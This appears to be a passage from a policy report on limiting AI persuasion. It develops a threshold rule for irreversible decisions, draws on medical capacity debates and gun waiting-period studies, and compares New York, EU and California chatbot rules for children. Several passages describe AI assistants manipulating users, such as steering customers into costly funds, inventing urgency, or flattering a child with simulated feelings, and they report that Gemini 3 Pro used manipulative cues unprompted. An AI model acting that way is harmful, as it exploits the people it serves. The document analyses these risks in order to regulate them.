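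The thresholds also apply at different times. A developer checks a model against a CCL or a risk tier before release, when it can still change the model for everyone but can only guess how operators will use it. Article 5 applies to a product that people are using. Authorities can act before anyone is harmed if significant harm is reasonably likely, though in practice they may not hear of an assistant until people complain.

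An operator cannot rely on the developer's result to show that its product is safe. Gemini 3 Pro was below Google DeepMind's CCL, but a bank could break European law by instructing a model at that level to invent deadlines for anxious customers. Conversely, a bank that used a model above the CCL only to explain fees might break no law.

Suppose an assistant quietly steers 100,000 customers into a fund that costs each of them an extra £160 a year. The total, £16 million a year, is far below the scale that OpenAI, and presumably Google DeepMind, would count as severe. Each customer's loss is small enough for the bank to argue that it is not significant under Article 5. The assistant might persuade only 10% of the people it talks to, well under the 60% threshold. Catching it would require a threshold for this kind of decision, measured among the bank's own customers and set low enough to trigger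 a response before the money goes into the fund.

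## Why irreversible decisions call for a lower threshold

How low such a threshold should be depends partly on how easily a customer can undo a mistake. A bank can let its assistant talk fairly freely if she can move her money back next week at little cost, but even a small chance that the assistant misled her may be too much if she can never get the money back.

### A simple rule

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. It uses four quantities:

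- *p* is the chance that the assistant's influence has produced a choice the person would reject on reflection.
- *L* is the loss if it has.
- *r* is the share of that loss she can recover, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- *B* is the benefit of letting the influence proceed, compared with whatever the bank would do instead, such as making her wait.

If the choice is a mistake, the part of the loss she never recovers is *L*(1 − *r*). The expected permanent loss is that amount multiplied by *p*. Letting the influence proceed makes sense only if this is no greater than the benefit:

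*p* × *L*(1 − *r*) ≤ *B*, or *p* ≤ *B* / (*L*(1 − *r*))

With *B* = 100 and *L* = 1,000, the limit on *p* changes as follows:

| Share recoverable (*r*) | Permanent loss | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 250 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The limit falls fastest at the top of the table. It drops by four-fifths when a decision goes from 90% recoverable to 50%, but only by half from 50% to 0%. Even a partly reversible decision can therefore need a much lower threshold.

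At *r* = 0.9 the limit on *p* is 1, so the bank could allow influence that was certain to produce a choice the customer would reject. The rule permits this because it counts the benefit even when the choice is a mistake. If the customer benefits only when the choice is sound, the highest acceptable *p* becomes *B* / (*B* + *L*(1 − *r*)), which is 0.5 at *r* = 0.9 and about 0.09 at *r* = 0. Both versions count only outcome harm, not process harm.

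The bank could estimate *p* for a group of customers with the disclosure test. Suppose 30 out of 200 say they would undo the decision once they know how the assistant persuaded them. Then *p* is about 0.15, which is acceptable when half the loss is recoverable but too high when none is. With only 200 customers, the true value could easily be anywhere between 0.10 and 0.20.

Researchers cannot run experiments on the most serious decisions. Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing participants real harm, so they use minor losses as an indicator of larger ones. Their results also differed by domain, so an estimate of *p* from a small investment may not apply to a decision about surgery.

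### Option value

The rule treats the decision as if the customer had to make it now. Often she could wait, and waiting is worth more when she cannot undo the choice and expects to learn something in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for land development. A government cannot restore a wilderness after developing it, so preserving it for now keeps both options open. If people are likely to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, this has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

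Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

Suppose the woman with the savings is considering an account that locks her money away for five years. There is a 90% chance that she will earn an extra £200 and a 10% chance that she will need the money early and lose £1,000. In a month she will find out whether her landlord is selling her home, and so whether she will need the money early. If she waits until then to decide, the possible gain falls to £180.

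| What she does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commits today | 0.9 × £200 − 0.1 × £1,000 = £80 |
| Waits a month, learns the answer, then decides | 0.9 × £180 = £162 |
| Waits a month, learns nothing, then commits | 0.9 × £180 − 0.1 × £1,000 = £62 |
| Commits today, with 90% of any loss recoverable | 0.9 × £200 − 0.1 × £100 = £170 |

Waiting has twice the expected value of committing today. An assistant could still recommend committing today in good faith, because that also has a positive expected value. Waiting loses its advantage if she learns nothing during the month, or if she can recover most of the loss.

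A compulsory delay is therefore useful only if something happens during it. A customer whom an AI has just persuaded may benefit most from learning how it persuaded her. She could also explain the argument to somebody else and see whether it still convinces her.

She may also be able to commit only part of the money. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some standard results need modifying when a developer can build a little at a time. Similarly, the woman could lock away £2,000 and keep the other £18,000 accessible until she hears from her landlord.

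### The sliding scale in medicine

Medical ethicists have argued about a similar rule since the 1980s. Before doctors act on a patient's consent or refusal, they need to know that she has decision-making capacity, the ability to make that particular decision for herself. The law in many Western countries presumes that adults have this capacity. If a patient lacks it, someone else decides for her.

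In 1984 the ethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale, on which a patient must show more ability to decide as her choice becomes more dangerous. In *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock (1986) defended a version that balances a patient's right to decide against her welfare. An English court took the same view in a 1992 case about refusing treatment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

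A case from *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, shows the scale at work. An assessor decided that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to choose what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that some foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she did have capacity. Her abilities may not have changed at all. (Two different people assessed her, so they may simply have disagreed.)

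The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* compares capacity to the skill of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is equally skilled whether failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast or losing a place at chef school. Supporters of the sliding scale think it fair to demand better odds when the consequences of failure are worse. The entry concedes that this demand seems to be about protecting people rather than how able they are.

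#### Wicclair's objection

The philosopher Mark Wicclair argued in 1991 that the sliding scale confuses two questions, whether a patient is able to decide and whether others should let her. On a sliding scale, she could be competent to accept an operation but not to refuse it, although she has to understand the same facts either way. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) similarly ties competence to a kind of decision, whichever option the patient chooses.

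Wicclair also saw room for abuse. Doctors who thought a refusal too dangerous could raise the standard for competence until the patient failed, and still claim that they never overrule a competent patient. Where the standard is low, a badly confused patient might pass just by agreeing with her doctor.

Some defenders accept the asymmetry. Dan Brock replied that people consent and refuse for different reasons, so they may reason well enough for one and not the other. Ian Wilks compared the patient to a middling tightrope walker, who might be competent to cross with a safety net but not without one. Pugh (2024) objects in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* that crossing a tightrope competently includes not getting hurt, whereas people can autonomously decide to do something that harms them.

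Thomas Douglas offers a more promising reply. He separates having capacity from passing a test of it. Doctors usually recommend treatments that are good for the patient. A patient who wrongly passes the test still gets a useful treatment if she agrees to it, but she may die if she refuses, so the test should be harder to pass for refusals.

Pugh objects that this ignores the opposite mistake, forcing treatment on someone who understood it and said no. That mistake also becomes more serious as the stakes rise, and moving the threshold only reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. He would keep the threshold where it is and require better evidence about whether the patient meets it, for example by calling in a specialist or asking her family about her long-held views. Better evidence reduces both kinds of mistake, but gathering it takes time and money and can distress the patient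 or make her doubt herself, so doctors should save it for risky decisions. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also explains the stricter standard as a matter of evidence, and avoids the claim that someone could be able to consent but unable to refuse.

Wilks had argued that there is no real difference, because a teacher who marks less carefully has in effect lowered the standard. Pugh replies that an easy exam lets more students through without changing which of them learned the material. He seems right, and the difference matters in practice. A doctor who needs better evidence has to look for it, but one who only raises the bar can say no without looking further.

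#### What carries over to AI

An influence limit restricts the assistant, not the customer. If the bank's assistant has to stop recommending the fund, the woman can still buy it, and nobody has declared her incompetent. Wicclair's worry about paternalism therefore has much less force here, unless the bank blocks her from buying the fund.

Pugh's objection to Douglas is a more serious problem for the rule, because *B* must include the harm of interfering with a sound decision. If that harm grows in proportion to the possible loss, irreversibility does not lower the threshold. With *L* = 10,000 and *B* = 1,000, the limit at *r* = 0 is still 0.1.

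Whether *B* grows in this way depends on what the bank does at the threshold. If it refuses the transfer, it takes the decision away from her, and if she was right, that is worse the more the decision matters to her. But asking her to confirm in two days inconveniences her about as much for £20,000 as for £200, unless she has a real deadline. Irreversible decisions therefore justify a low threshold for mild responses, such as a pause or a neutral second explanation, but a veto needs much stronger evidence.

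### What waiting periods achieve and cost

Some of the best evidence on compulsory delay comes from American gun laws. Several states make buyers wait, usually 3 to 14 days, between paying for a gun and taking it home. One purpose is to give a suicidal crisis time to pass. The effects of these laws show whether a short wait can prevent an irreversible act.

They probably do prevent some suicides, though estimates of how many vary widely:

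- Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, compared counties from 1959 to 2019 as states adopted the laws at different times. They found 12% fewer gun suicides and no sign that people switched to other methods.
- Arnold and Priestley (2025) found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026).
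- Goh and colleagues associated waiting periods with a 13% lower rate of gun suicide, as *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) reports.
- *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated a fall of only 2%, with a 71% probability that the laws reduced gun suicides at all.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 12% figure. An earlier version of the paper, which Hadah and Compta first wrote in 2021 and revised in August 2025, found a smaller overall reduction that was not statistically significant. In the 2026 version, gun suicides rose by 4.5% after states repealed their waiting periods, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. A gun law should not have that effect, which suggests something else was changing in those states. The 37% fall that the paper reports among white people, who account for most gun suicides, is also hard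 to reconcile with an overall fall of 12%.

The research organisation RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies for the latest edition of its gun policy review. It still rates the evidence on waiting periods as moderate, according to We Are The Mighty's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026).

The best length for the wait is less clear. Hadah and colleagues found that each extra day was associated with fewer gun suicides, while *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that waits of two to seven days were the most effective.

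#### The cost of making people wait

Nearly everyone who has to wait for a gun would never have used it for suicide. Hunters may miss a weekend of hunting, and someone with a violent former partner may spend a dangerous week unarmed. Hadah and colleagues value the lives saved at $41 billion a year but subtract nothing for these burdens.

The threshold rule shows how large the costs would have to be to outweigh the benefit. Americans buy roughly 15 million guns a year. If waiting periods prevent 3,000 deaths a year, as Hadah and colleagues estimate, they save one life for every 5,000 purchases, so *p* is 0.0002. The paper values a life at $13.7 million, and *r* is 0:

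0.0002 × $13.7 million = $2,740

On these figures, the wait is worthwhile unless it costs the average buyer more than $2,740. If the laws reduce gun suicides by 2% instead of 12%, the break-even cost falls to about $450. Most people would probably put the cost of a few days' wait below that, but a buyer in real danger would put it higher.

#### From guns to AI

A suicidal crisis may pass within days, but in the largest political experiment more than a third of the AI's effect remained after a month. None of these studies measured the effect after two or three days, when much of it may persist. If a bank made customers wait two days but told them nothing new, most might come back equally convinced.

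People can also get around a delay. Arnold and Priestley found the largest effects in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. A bank customer can open an account elsewhere on her phone, without traveling. If the assistant has already persuaded her, the bank's delay may only send her to a competitor.

A right to cancel is an alternative to a waiting period. European consumer law gives people 14 days to withdraw from many contracts they make at a distance, though it exempts investments whose price moves with the market. A right to cancel raises *r* by letting people reverse a mistake, while a waiting period lowers *p* by giving them a chance to catch it first. The right to cancel is more convenient for people who are happy with their decision. But it protects a customer only if she realises that something went wrong, and participants in the persuasion experiments were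 poor at noticing false claims. When a decision could cause a large permanent loss, it is safer to ask her to confirm beforehand.

### Surgery, money and self-harm

Suppose a hospital's assistant discusses a knee replacement with a patient. Surgeons cannot put the old joint back, so *r* is close to 0. She has been in pain for years, and waiting usually adds only two more weeks of it, so *B* is small. If *B* is 100 and *L* is 10,000, the highest acceptable *p* is 0.01. At that level, the hospital should not let the assistant push her towards the operation. The assistant can explain the risks, and a surgeon can check her reasons before she commits.

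Removing a burst appendix is equally irreversible, but waiting two weeks could kill the patient. *B* is now very large, so the assistant should tell her plainly to get to a hospital. Inventing urgency is manipulative, but here the urgency is real and is the most important fact she needs.

For a transfer of £20,000, *r* depends on where the money goes. The woman can usually sell an ordinary fund within days, though perhaps at a lower price. She cannot easily get out of a five-year account, and money she sends to a fraudster may be gone within the hour. A bank that sets its threshold only by the size of the transfer would treat all three alike. Her plans also matter, because she could lose a house she wants to buy if the money is unavailable for a month, even if she later gets all of it back.

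The law could raise *r* for money but not for surgery. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that contracts resulting from AI manipulation should be invalid. He argues that English and Italian law fail to deal with manipulation that involves no deception, partly because they treat a person's motive for signing as irrelevant. His proposal would help a customer whom the assistant had frightened with true statements. She would still need to prove the manipulation, perhaps years later and against a bank with better lawyers, so the bank should not assume that *r* is close to 1 just because she could sue.

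A developer should forbid an assistant from influencing people towards self-harm, without waiting for a measured effect to cross a threshold. Such influence has no benefit to weigh against the loss, so *B* is 0 and so is the highest acceptable *p*. It is harder to decide how far an assistant may go to steer people away from self-harm.

### Influence that keeps options open

If a day's delay costs the woman at most £2, the expected loss from urging her to sleep on her decision cannot exceed £2, however likely the advice is to be wrong. The rule therefore allows an assistant to push harder for waiting than for committing. The same reasoning supports continuing to urge a suicidal user to call a crisis line after they have said no.

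Irreversibility is a good reason to let an assistant be more persistent, but not to let it lie. In the political experiments, telling a model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, so banning falsehoods would probably not make an assistant much less persuasive here either. A suicidal user who catches the assistant in a lie may also stop talking to it, which removes an option the assistant was trying to preserve.

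A looser limit would also be easy to exploit. A bank that profits from cheap deposits could have its assistant tell customers to "keep their options open" every time they think of leaving. Each delay is harmless and reversible, but together they cause a loss that can't be reversed. If the woman's savings lose 3% of their purchasing power a year after interest, £20,000 will be worth about £14,750 in today's money after ten years. The looser limit should cover a single delay and tighten each time the assistant recommends another. It should not apply when the operator profits from the delay.

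#### When waiting is irreversible too

The strongest objection to this approach is that delay and refusal can close options as permanently as action does. Pugh's main example is a patient called Joe, who needs a safe operation to remove an early cancer. If an assistant encourages Joe to put it off, he keeps the option of surgery for now, but the cancer may spread until surgery can no longer save him. The OECD likewise says of public investment that going without a policy's benefits can be as irreversible as paying for it.

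The rule can handle this if *B* includes the value of avoiding losses that waiting might cause. In the original case, *B* was 100, *L* was 1,000 and nothing was recoverable, so the highest acceptable *p* was 0.1. If waiting also carries a 5% chance of a permanent loss of 10,000, avoiding that risk is worth 500, so *B* rises to 600 and the limit on *p* rises to 0.6. The decision depends on how much worse one path is than the other, so an operator that considers only whether an *action* is irreversible will get cases like Joe's wrong.

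Operators have a reason to make this mistake. If an assistant talks someone into a disastrous operation, there is a transcript and probably a lawsuit. But if it makes a thousand patients slightly more hesitant and two die as a result, the hospital may never connect the deaths to the assistant. To correct for this, the hospital would have to measure the assistant's effect on how often patients refuse or delay treatment.

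When both options are dangerous, Pugh's demand for better evidence is more useful, and a compulsory wait is the wrong response. If Joe tells the hospital's assistant that he has decided against surgery, it should arrange for him to talk to his surgeon that day. It should also give her the transcript, so that she can check whether something the assistant told him led him to refuse. It should not press him to change his mind or make him take a week to think.

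## Limits for children

The threshold rule for irreversible decisions depends on how likely someone is to reject a choice on reflection. That likelihood is hard even to define for a nine-year-old, who has not yet become the adult who will reflect on the choice. Children are also slower than adults to notice that someone is trying to persuade them, and often worse at resisting when they do. Lawmakers in New York, California and the EU have responded with rules for chatbots that are much more specific than the general thresholds.

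### How children differ from adults

Most of the evidence on whether children recognise persuasion comes from studies of television advertising. In 1974 Thomas Robertson and John Rossiter asked American schoolboys what commercials were for. They found that 53% of six- and seven-year-olds recognised an attempt to persuade, compared with 87% of eight- and nine-year-olds and 99% of ten- and eleven-year-olds. Owen Carter and colleagues (2011) showed a McDonald's advertisement to 594 Australian children aged 4 to 12, and distinguished knowing that an advertiser wants to sell something from knowing that it is trying to change what the viewer thinks. Most children understood the intent to sell by 7 or 8, and 90% did by 11 or 12, but only 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds understood the intent to persuade.

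S. 4199, a bill before the U.S. Congress, warns that chatbots may weave advertising into their answers, where many young users lack the skills to spot it. Television advertisements are easier to recognize because they have a beginning and an end. A 12-year-old who knows that a shop wants her money may not wonder why an assistant keeps mentioning one brand of headphones. In the experiments on sponsored products, adults often missed such advertising too, so the gap between children and adults may be smaller for chatbots than for television.

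Recognising persuasion gives only limited protection. Sonia Livingstone and Ellen Helsper (2006) reviewed research on food advertising and found little sign that it affected teenagers less than younger children, although teenagers understand it far better. They suggested that different techniques work at different ages. Emma Boyland and colleagues (2016) pooled 18 studies that measured how much people ate after seeing food advertisements. Children ate 0.56 standard deviations more, while adults ate no more. The confidence interval for children was wide (0.18 to 0.94), and the studies measured eating, which is different from accepting an argument.

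Resistance to other people's influence seems to develop later. Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan (2007) gave questionnaires on peer influence to more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30. Resistance rose steadily between ages 14 and 18 and changed little before or after.

A few experiments have involved machines that talk:

- Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) asked children aged 7 to 9 to compare the lengths of lines. Alone, the children were right 87% of the time. When three small robots in the room gave wrong answers, the figure fell to 75%, and about three-quarters of the children's errors matched the robots' answers. Adults did not follow the robots.
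- Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that a person secretly controlled. Most concluded that it had feelings and could be a friend, though fewer of the 15-year-olds did.
- Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's reply to an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend, and in the other it stressed that it was not human. The children more often preferred the friend. Those who did had more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and peers.

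The robots were physically present, and Kim's participants only read transcripts. The large persuasion experiments recruited adults, so nobody knows whether a chatbot that moves an adult by 12 points would move a 12-year-old by 5 or by 30. Researchers could test this with little risk by using a harmless question, such as which of two invented breakfast cereals is healthier.

The third difference is that a child's values are still forming. An adult can compare an assistant's recommendations with what she already cares about. A child who talks to an assistant every day may acquire some of her standards from it, and then judge its influence by those standards. If it teaches her to care mainly about winning, she may well be grateful at 25, but her gratitude would be poor evidence that the influence was acceptable. The reflection and disclosure tests both rely on judgements like hers.

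This openness continues past age 18. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin (1989) found that Americans' political attitudes were least stable in the youngest group they studied, aged 18 to 25. Children's openness is a reason to ask who is shaping their values and for what purpose, but not to keep them free of influence, since parents and teachers are supposed to shape those values.

### Evolving capacities and parental consent

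Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), parents should guide children "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". A parent's authority over a decision should shrink as the child becomes able to make it. Similarly, the Gillick case of 1985 established in English law that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands it well enough.

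Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell (1982) gave hypothetical medical decisions to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21. The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood and reasoned less well, but usually made the same choices. The interviews were calm and nobody pressed for an answer, so the results don't show how well a 14-year-old would reason with an assistant pushing her.

Parental consent usually substitutes for a young child's own, but it cannot settle whether an influence is acceptable, partly because parents often don't know what they are consenting to. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI every week, while parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative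 AI, 14% confided in it, which a parent who agreed only to homework help has not consented to.

Parents also have no right to agree to some things on a child's behalf. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", which adults hold in trust until the child can use it. Suppose a father asks an assistant to frighten his daughter out of applying to a distant university. His permission doesn't make the scare story a good reason for her to stay.

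An older child may need advice that her parents don't want her to get. In *KIDS Act would require age checks get online* (2026), a criticism of an American bill with the same name as the European proposal, EFF asks whether young people could still seek advice about a parent's gambling problem. Requiring that parent's permission would defeat the purpose of seeking advice elsewhere.

Parents know their own child better than any developer does, so it makes sense to let them decide whether a nine-year-old uses a chatbot at all, while the law bans certain techniques even if parents would allow them.

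### New York's twelve features

New York has gone furthest in writing such a list. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines "unsafe AI companion features" as design features that, at any point in an interaction, do any of the following:

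- (a) suggest that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions;
- (b) state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
- (c) present output as its own opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks for them;
- (d) flatter the user or engage in sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear;
- (e) bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
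- (f) use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
- (g) deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature;
- (h) simulate companionship or deceive minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
- (i) endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
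- (j) encourage secrecy about the conversations, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals and appropriate adults;
- (k) put user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
- (l) produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Most of these limits apply to conduct, and none requires proof that a child changed her mind or came to harm. Reviewers therefore don't have to measure influence on one person. They can find an AI's false claim to have feelings, for example, by reading the transcript.

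It is less clear how much of the behaviour breaks the law. The words "at any point" suggest that a single flattering reply is enough. But the ban applies to "design features", so an operator could argue that one flattering reply in 10,000 is an error. Models do make such errors. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, used manipulative cues without being asked to.

The list also covers less than a ban on manipulation would. An assistant that gave a teenager an invented deadline or exaggerated a danger, without mentioning its own feelings, might not match any of the twelve items on it.

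#### Who must comply

The law applies to anyone who provides a "covered AI companion" to users in New York. The term includes any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation in ordinary language, so the law covers general assistants as well as companion apps. It exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts systems that only handle customer service, give information about a company's products, or offer research or technical help, if they cannot respond on other topics.

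A bank's assistant that could discuss only accounts might therefore be exempt, even if it flattered a 16-year-old into opening one. The bank's opponents could answer that the exemption covers only "strictly" providing information, and that flattery goes beyond this. Either way, the exemption depends on the range of topics rather than on whether the operator has something to sell, which seems a mistake in a law about influence.

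The text defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. Operators cannot avoid the limits by not finding out a user's age, because they may provide the twelve features only to someone who is not a covered minor and only after using an approved method to determine this. In effect, everyone gets the restricted version until an age check shows that they are not a covered minor.

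Only the attorney general can sue under the text. The remedies include court orders, damages, repayment of profits, destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it, and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The text does not specify whether to count violations by reply, by child or by feature. If the count is by child, one feature that reached 1,000 children could bring penalties of up to $25 million.

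### Europe's test of emotional dependency

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The AI Act already bans exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, but only if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The proposed rule would apply earlier, when providers design their products.

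The European test depends on a probable effect on the child, whereas most of New York's list covers what the chatbot writes. So the European rule can cover a pattern that no single reply reveals. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. Each message seems harmless, but after several months she may turn to it instead of to people.

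The disadvantage is that somebody has to predict the dependency. Suppose a provider defines it as serious distress when access ends, and runs a trial of two versions of a companion. If 5% of teenagers using the plainer version and 8% of those using the warmer one were distressed, the provider would need about 1,050 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, it would be unclear whether 8% counts as "likely". The word could refer to the typical child or to a foreseeable minority. The second reading would protect children much better, because Kim and colleagues found that the children most drawn to a friendly chatbot were the ones already struggling. Roeingh also points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

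Article 14 would also stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts one evening, the chatbot could take that into account the next day. New York's twelve-hour rule should include a similar exception, but currently has none.

*EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI companions would be off by default for minors, but parents could turn them on. On social media, children under 13 generally could not have accounts, and those aged 13 and 14 would need limited accounts supervised by a parent. Galissaire asks for evidence to justify treating AI companions more leniently. In the French survey, 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used companions, although most such services set a minimum age of 13. Parental controls may be a weak safeguard,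 because only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use of generative AI.

The proposal could still change, because the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Parliament has already asked for more, calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with parental consent for those aged 13 to 16 (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

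The British government has proposed a narrower ban, on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. In *Intimate Functionality*, McStay (2026) objects that teenagers overwhelmingly use ChatGPT, and treat it as a confidant instead of a romantic partner. If he is right, a rule based on the type of product would miss most of the influence chatbots have on teenagers. The European and New York rules avoid this problem by covering general chatbots too.

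### California and the developers' own rules

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, relies much more on telling children what they are talking to. According to the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, an operator must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must do so at least every three hours. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but the law does not ban flattery or simulated affection.

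The three-hour threshold is generous, since a child could talk to a companion chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every evening without ever having to see the reminder. Knowing that a chatbot is artificial may not reduce its influence on her either, since the children in Kim's study knew they were comparing chatbots and still preferred the friendlier one.

SB 243 is stronger than New York's law in one respect because it lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000, so a family doesn't have to wait for the attorney general to act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains this right and warns that companies may be unsure which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

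In September 2026 California enacted more laws, which require developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, ABC News reports. The laws also limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). An audit could catch risks that a list of features leaves out, provided the auditor can see real conversations.

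Character.AI, a companion service, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. The following month, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI wants its models to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage them to seek support from people offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and avoid romantic roleplay with them.

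OpenAI's principles are closer to the idea of evolving capacities than any of the three laws is, because applying them requires judgement about what suits a teenager. They are also much harder to enforce, since the company wrote them and can change them. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children.

### The same encouragement at three ages

Suppose a user tells a general assistant that she wants to give up the violin after three years. The assistant has never heard her play, but it replies that she has a rare gift and that it would be sad if she stopped. It asks her to practise tonight and report back tomorrow.

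If she is nine, she may believe both the compliment and the sadness, and practise to avoid upsetting the AI. The process harm is serious because neither reason is real. The likely outcome harm is small, since she can still give up next month and may be glad she kept going. A better reply would tell her that many people find the third year hard, ask which part she dislikes, and suggest talking to her teacher or a parent.

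At sixteen she is harder to fool than the nine-year-old, and she probably knows that software cannot be sad about a violin. But the compliment may still sway her, and it could do her more harm than it would the younger child if she is choosing between music and science for her last two years of school. She can also make better use of a frank answer. The assistant could explain how competitive music colleges are and urge her to get an honest assessment from a professional, which might be too blunt for a child of nine.

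An adult who plays for pleasure may have asked for a coach that nags her, and she can switch the nagging off. The claim that she has a rare gift is still baseless, but she has years of experience with people who praise her for their own reasons.

New York would bar the reply for both the nine-year-old and the sixteen-year-old because it simulates emotion, makes an emotional appeal and flatters. The adult could receive it after passing an age check. Under the European proposal, the provider would have to ask whether a chatbot that habitually talks this way is likely to make children dependent, and a single reply would be little evidence of that. SB 243 would allow the reply at all three ages, provided the children received the required notices.

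### Objections to limits by age

#### Vague terms

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories of prohibited behaviour are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to distinguish them from ordinary responsiveness. For example, telling a child that her proof is correct and elegant might be flattery or good teaching. Operators face penalties of up to $25,000, so they may remove useful praise along with flattery.

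The attorney general can write regulations and could use them to define flattery as praise that nothing in the child's work supports. That definition would allow the compliment about the proof and forbid the one about the violin. Some cases would still be hard to decide, and an AI judge may not help much with them, since the one that labelled Gemini's cues was unreliable on borderline replies. Published examples of what is and isn't allowed would help operators more than a longer definition.

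#### Age checks on adults

To give children a different chatbot, a service must work out which users are children. New York accepts a user's own statement about her age only if she says she is a minor. Operators must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information immediately afterwards, with narrow exceptions. The European duties would likewise apply unless a provider has established that the user is over 18, according to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*.

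Errors in age checks would affect many adults. Suppose a service has a million adult users and 100,000 minors, and its age check classifies 95% of each group correctly. The service would restrict 95,000 minors and 50,000 adults, so about a third of the people with the restricted version would be adults. It would also give 5,000 minors the adult version.

How much a restricted default version affects adults depends on what it leaves out. Few adults would be worse off without flattery, but losing an assistant's memory of their medical history would be a real disadvantage, and some would have to prove their age to get it back. Fewer would have to if the default version left out only what nobody needs, such as false claims to be human, and memory had a separate age check.

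#### Lost benefits

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked New York's legislators to set the bill aside. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would cover tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools. The later text exempts some single-purpose systems but would probably still cover a tutoring tool that can also discuss a pupil's interests.

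Conversational agents can help children learn. Ying Xu and colleagues (2022) had 117 children aged 3 to 6 listen to a story told by either a person or a conversational agent, with or without questions along the way. The agent's questions improved the children's understanding about as much as the person's did. New York's list doesn't prevent a chatbot from asking such questions. However, a chatbot tutor might have to stop implying that it is the child's teacher, and it might not be allowed to store from one day to the next the fact that she has dyslexia. Nobody has shown that simulated feelings help children learn, so banning them probably does little harm. The rule on memory does more harm, which could be reduced by an exception for information that a child or parent chooses to save.

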